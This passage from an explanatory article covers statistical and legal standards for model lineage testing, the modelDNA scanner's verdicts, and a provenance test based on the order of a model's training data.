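If *e* is 1 in 1,000, the ratio cannot exceed 1,000, whether the p-value is 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻³⁰⁰. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, a reported match would leave roughly even odds. DNA evidence has the same weakness. A laboratory may calculate that only one person in a billion would match by coincidence, but that figure doesn't include the chance that somebody swapped two samples.

The equivalent mistakes in lineage testing are easy to make. An uploader can publish the wrong file, or a script can load the same model twice and report a perfect match. Documentation can also be wrong. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence of such an error for pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model that researchers often use to study training. Its name and documentation indicate training on a version of the Pile dataset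 with duplicates removed, but the test linked the model to the original version, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

File conversion can also hide a real match. A common tool for converting Llama-style models to the GGUF file format reorders the rows of their query and key matrices, so a direct comparison of those matrices could make an ordinary copy look unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir had to reverse this reordering in their scanner to make converted copies line up with the originals.

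The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and nobody can estimate the real one from benchmarks, because their compilers choose models with well-documented histories. An investigator can reduce the risk by checking file hashes and running the same code on one pair of models known to be related and another known to be independent. It also helps to have someone else repeat the analysis, unless both people download the same mislabeled file.

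### What each use requires

The right threshold depends on the relative cost of the two possible errors. If acting on a false match costs *F* and ignoring a true one costs *M*, acting is worthwhile when the probability of a relationship exceeds

$$\frac{F}{F+M}.$$

The cost ratios in the table are only illustrations. A court doesn't choose its threshold this way.

| Use | Cost of a false match relative to a miss | Probability needed |
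|---|---|---|
| Screening a model hub for closer review | 1 to 20 | About 5% |
| Correcting a model's recorded parent | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Accusing a developer in public | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| Proving an ordinary civil claim | Not applicable | Above 50% |

**Screening a hub.** A false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time, while a miss could leave a descendant of a faulty model in use. A 5% chance of a real relationship can therefore be enough to flag a model for review. Reaching even 5% requires a very low false-positive rate, because a hub with millions of models produces so many comparisons. It makes sense to run a quick scan first and then test the hits more thoroughly. Bin Adil and Aamir's scanner reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model in about two minutes, instead of downloading all 15 gigabytes.

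**Correcting a recorded parent.** There is usually a specific candidate, which makes the prior much higher, and the uploader can object to a mistaken correction. Naming the right relative is difficult because a symmetric score can't show which model came first, and a sibling may match as well as the parent. If other evidence doesn't settle this, the record should list the models only as related. Bin Adil and Aamir's scanner reports an inconsistency only if the weights contradict an uploader's explicit claim with high confidence, and it never treats a blank field as a false statement.

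Publicly accusing a developer of copying a model requires strong evidence, because a false accusation can damage the developer's reputation even after a retraction. If an investigator misses a copy, someone else can still test the public weights. Before going public, an accuser should have a p-value from a justified null model or a reference set of similar models, confirmation by another method, and an answer to innocent explanations such as a shared public component. The accuser should also give the developer a chance to respond. Zhang and Goldstein report p-values below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ but write that their method is "not designed to make direct accusations against any entity". *Training Leaves Traces* likewise warns that a score is not a legal determination and recommends combining it with metadata, release records and human review.

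**Proving a licence or legal claim.** US civil cases usually require a preponderance of the evidence. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *1.6 Burden of Proof* defines this as "more probably true than not true". A result that leaves the odds exactly even, like the one in the first example, would fail. Some claims require clear and convincing evidence, which the Ninth Circuit's *1.7 Burden of Proof* says must leave jurors with a firm belief that the claim is "highly probable". California's equivalent instruction, in Justia's *CACI No. 201. Highly Probable* (2003), quotes a ruling that links this standard to especially important individual interests, such as parental rights. Under the same ruling, even severe civil penalties can rest on a preponderance if no such interest is at stake. A commercial licence dispute would therefore usually require only a preponderance.

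English civil courts ask whether an event was more likely than not, as a case report in the Law Gazette explains. New Law Journal's *Re B (children)* (2008) summarizes a child-protection case in which the House of Lords held that the seriousness of an allegation doesn't raise this standard. Judges may still consider how improbable the alleged event was. In Bayesian terms, an improbable event has a lower prior, but the threshold for proof stays the same.

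A claimant could therefore win in court with a lower probability than a careful person would want before making a public accusation. But a court also hears the other side, and the claimant has to prove more than shared weights, because the law must protect the weights or a licence must restrict their use. In March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, in a dispute over an image model that a competitor had used in its B612 app. *China's First AI Model Infringement Case* (2026) describes the wrong as unauthorized use of the model's structure and parameters. According to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), the court protected the model under unfair-competition law but not copyright law. A claim based on copyright alone would have failed, even with strong evidence of copying.

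### How modelDNA words its verdicts

Bin Adil and Aamir have built this caution into modelDNA, which gives every scanned model one of eight verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | The same weights |
| Quantized copy | The same weights at a different precision |
| Fine-tune | A lightly modified descendant |
| Same lineage | A more heavily trained descendant |
| Likely merge | Strong matches in two different families |
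| Same family, unresolved | Suggestive evidence, or a tie between close relatives |
| No match | No match among the indexed models |
| Insufficient | Not enough usable evidence |

The scanner combines four kinds of similarity into a probability and reports a positive match at 0.90 or above. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it returns "unresolved". It also returns "unresolved" for ties, where two candidates from the same family both pass 0.90 and their probabilities are within 0.03 of each other. The verdict can therefore mean that a relationship is uncertain, or that it is clear but the exact parent is not. AlphaMonarch, for example, was "unresolved" despite a probability of 0.998.

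When the scanner can't compute one of the four similarities, it substitutes the average for unrelated pairs, so that a missing measurement doesn't count as evidence of copying. However, a "no match" verdict doesn't prove independence. SOLAR 10.7B got that verdict even though it derives from Mistral 7B, and "insufficient" would have been a fairer label.

The probabilities are less reliable than the verdicts. Bin Adil and Aamir fitted them on synthetic models and advise readers to take the exact values "with a grain of salt". On real models, they validated only the ranking and the threshold. A probability fitted this way also depends on how common related pairs were in the fitting data. If half of those pairs were related, a probability of 0.90 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. In a collection where only 1 pair in 100 is related, the same evidence would give a probability of about 8%.

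The scanner's standard wording is "statistically consistent with derivation from X". This is more neutral than calling a model stolen, but the Forensic Science Regulator advises experts to avoid "consistent with" when they have only one explanation to assess, since the findings may be equally consistent with another. The scanner reduces this problem by printing the scores of unrelated pairs beside each result. Even so, "derivation from X" implies that X came first, which a symmetric score cannot establish. It would be more accurate to say that the scores are, for example, 30 times more probable if the two models share an ancestor than if their developers trained them separately.

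### Records, checkpoints and a second method

Evidence from outside a test can change the probability that one model derives from another much more than a more precise test score can. Training logs are the easiest records to produce, but *Training Leaves Traces* points out that they depend on the honesty of whoever supplies them. Intermediate checkpoints are better because an investigator can run lineage tests on them. If the developer started from someone else's model, the earliest checkpoints should match that model most closely, whereas no checkpoint should match it if the developer started from random weights.

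The developer could still present checkpoints from an unrelated run. A proof-of-learning record makes this harder. The developer saves checkpoints and the data used between them, and an outsider repeats short stretches of training to see whether each checkpoint leads to the next. Repeating the last stretch connects the record to the released model. But the developer has to keep these records during training, and *Training Leaves Traces* notes that models already released often lack them.

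A second test of the weights is useful only to the extent that it could fail for different reasons than the first. If two tests each have a likelihood ratio of 30 and their errors are independent, the combined ratio is 900, but if they always make the same errors, it remains 30. The Forensic Science Regulator warns that treating dependent observations as independent counts the same evidence twice. Two scores based on the spread of the attention weights would provide largely the same evidence, whereas the order of the MLPs' hidden units provides separate evidence.

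Disagreement between methods can also be informative. Bin Adil and Aamir treat it as a possible sign of a disguised copy when two models have low direct similarity but similar singular values, although some unrelated models show the same pattern.

### The order of the training data

The test by Kuditipudi and colleagues relies on how models memorize their training data. Developers usually shuffle this data, and a language model tends to memorize later documents better than earlier ones. Its descendants inherit this pattern, which a model unconnected to the training run would show only by chance.

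The test needs a sample of the original developer's training documents and the position *tᵢ* of each document *xᵢ* in the training order. It calculates how probable the suspect model μ finds each document and subtracts the corresponding value for a reference model μ₀ known to be independent. The score is the Spearman correlation between these differences and the documents' positions:

$$\phi=\rho\big(\log\mu(x_i)-\log\mu_0(x_i),\;t_i\big).$$

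The reference model corrects for differences in how easy documents are to predict. This correction cut the text required by a factor of about ten.

The p-value is valid for the same reason as in the permutation test, with shuffled documents in place of shuffled hidden units. If the suspect is independent of the training run, every order of the documents is equally likely to match its scores, whatever the documents contain. In one comparison, a Pythia model's scores correlated with its own training order, while those of a separately trained model that had seen nearly the same data showed almost no correlation.

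The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many documents. A correlation of 0.01 across 10,000 documents has a p-value of about 0.16. The same correlation across a million documents has a p-value of about 10⁻²³.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 derivatives of the open Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. Four of the six were Pythia derivatives with 1.4 billion parameters, the smallest Pythia size tested. Three of those four had p-values above 10⁻⁵, but fine-tuning had made them much worse at predicting the original training data, with losses of 4.5 to 5.6 compared with about 3 for their parent.

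The signal can survive much further training. The test still gave a p-value below 10⁻⁴ for an OLMo model that had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens after the section of data whose order the researchers tested, though this took 256 million tokens of test data. The test also works on a model available only through an online service, even one that returns text without probabilities.

Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried to identify a model from its text alone. One test counts phrases that the text shares with different parts of the training data, and needed at least several hundred thousand tokens. The other repeats the end of the original training run with the data in different orders, then checks whether the original model assigns the suspect text an unusually high probability compared with the retrained versions. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, this test gave a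 median p-value of about 0.001, though the p-value is approximate and repeating even the end of a training run takes a lot of compute.

As a second method, the main test has an advantage over a symmetric weight comparison. If two developers separately fine-tune the same base model, their weights will match, but neither model should reflect the order of the other's fine-tuning data. A correlation with one developer's data order is therefore evidence that the other model came from that developer's run, but it doesn't prove that anyone copied weights. For example, Pythia includes models of several sizes trained on the same data in the same order, so the test could link them even though they started from separate random weights.

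Many developers are reluctant to disclose even part of the order of their training data. A dishonest accuser could also invent an order after examining the suspect model, putting the documents to which that model assigns the highest probability at the end. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the true order before the suspect model appears would rule this out.
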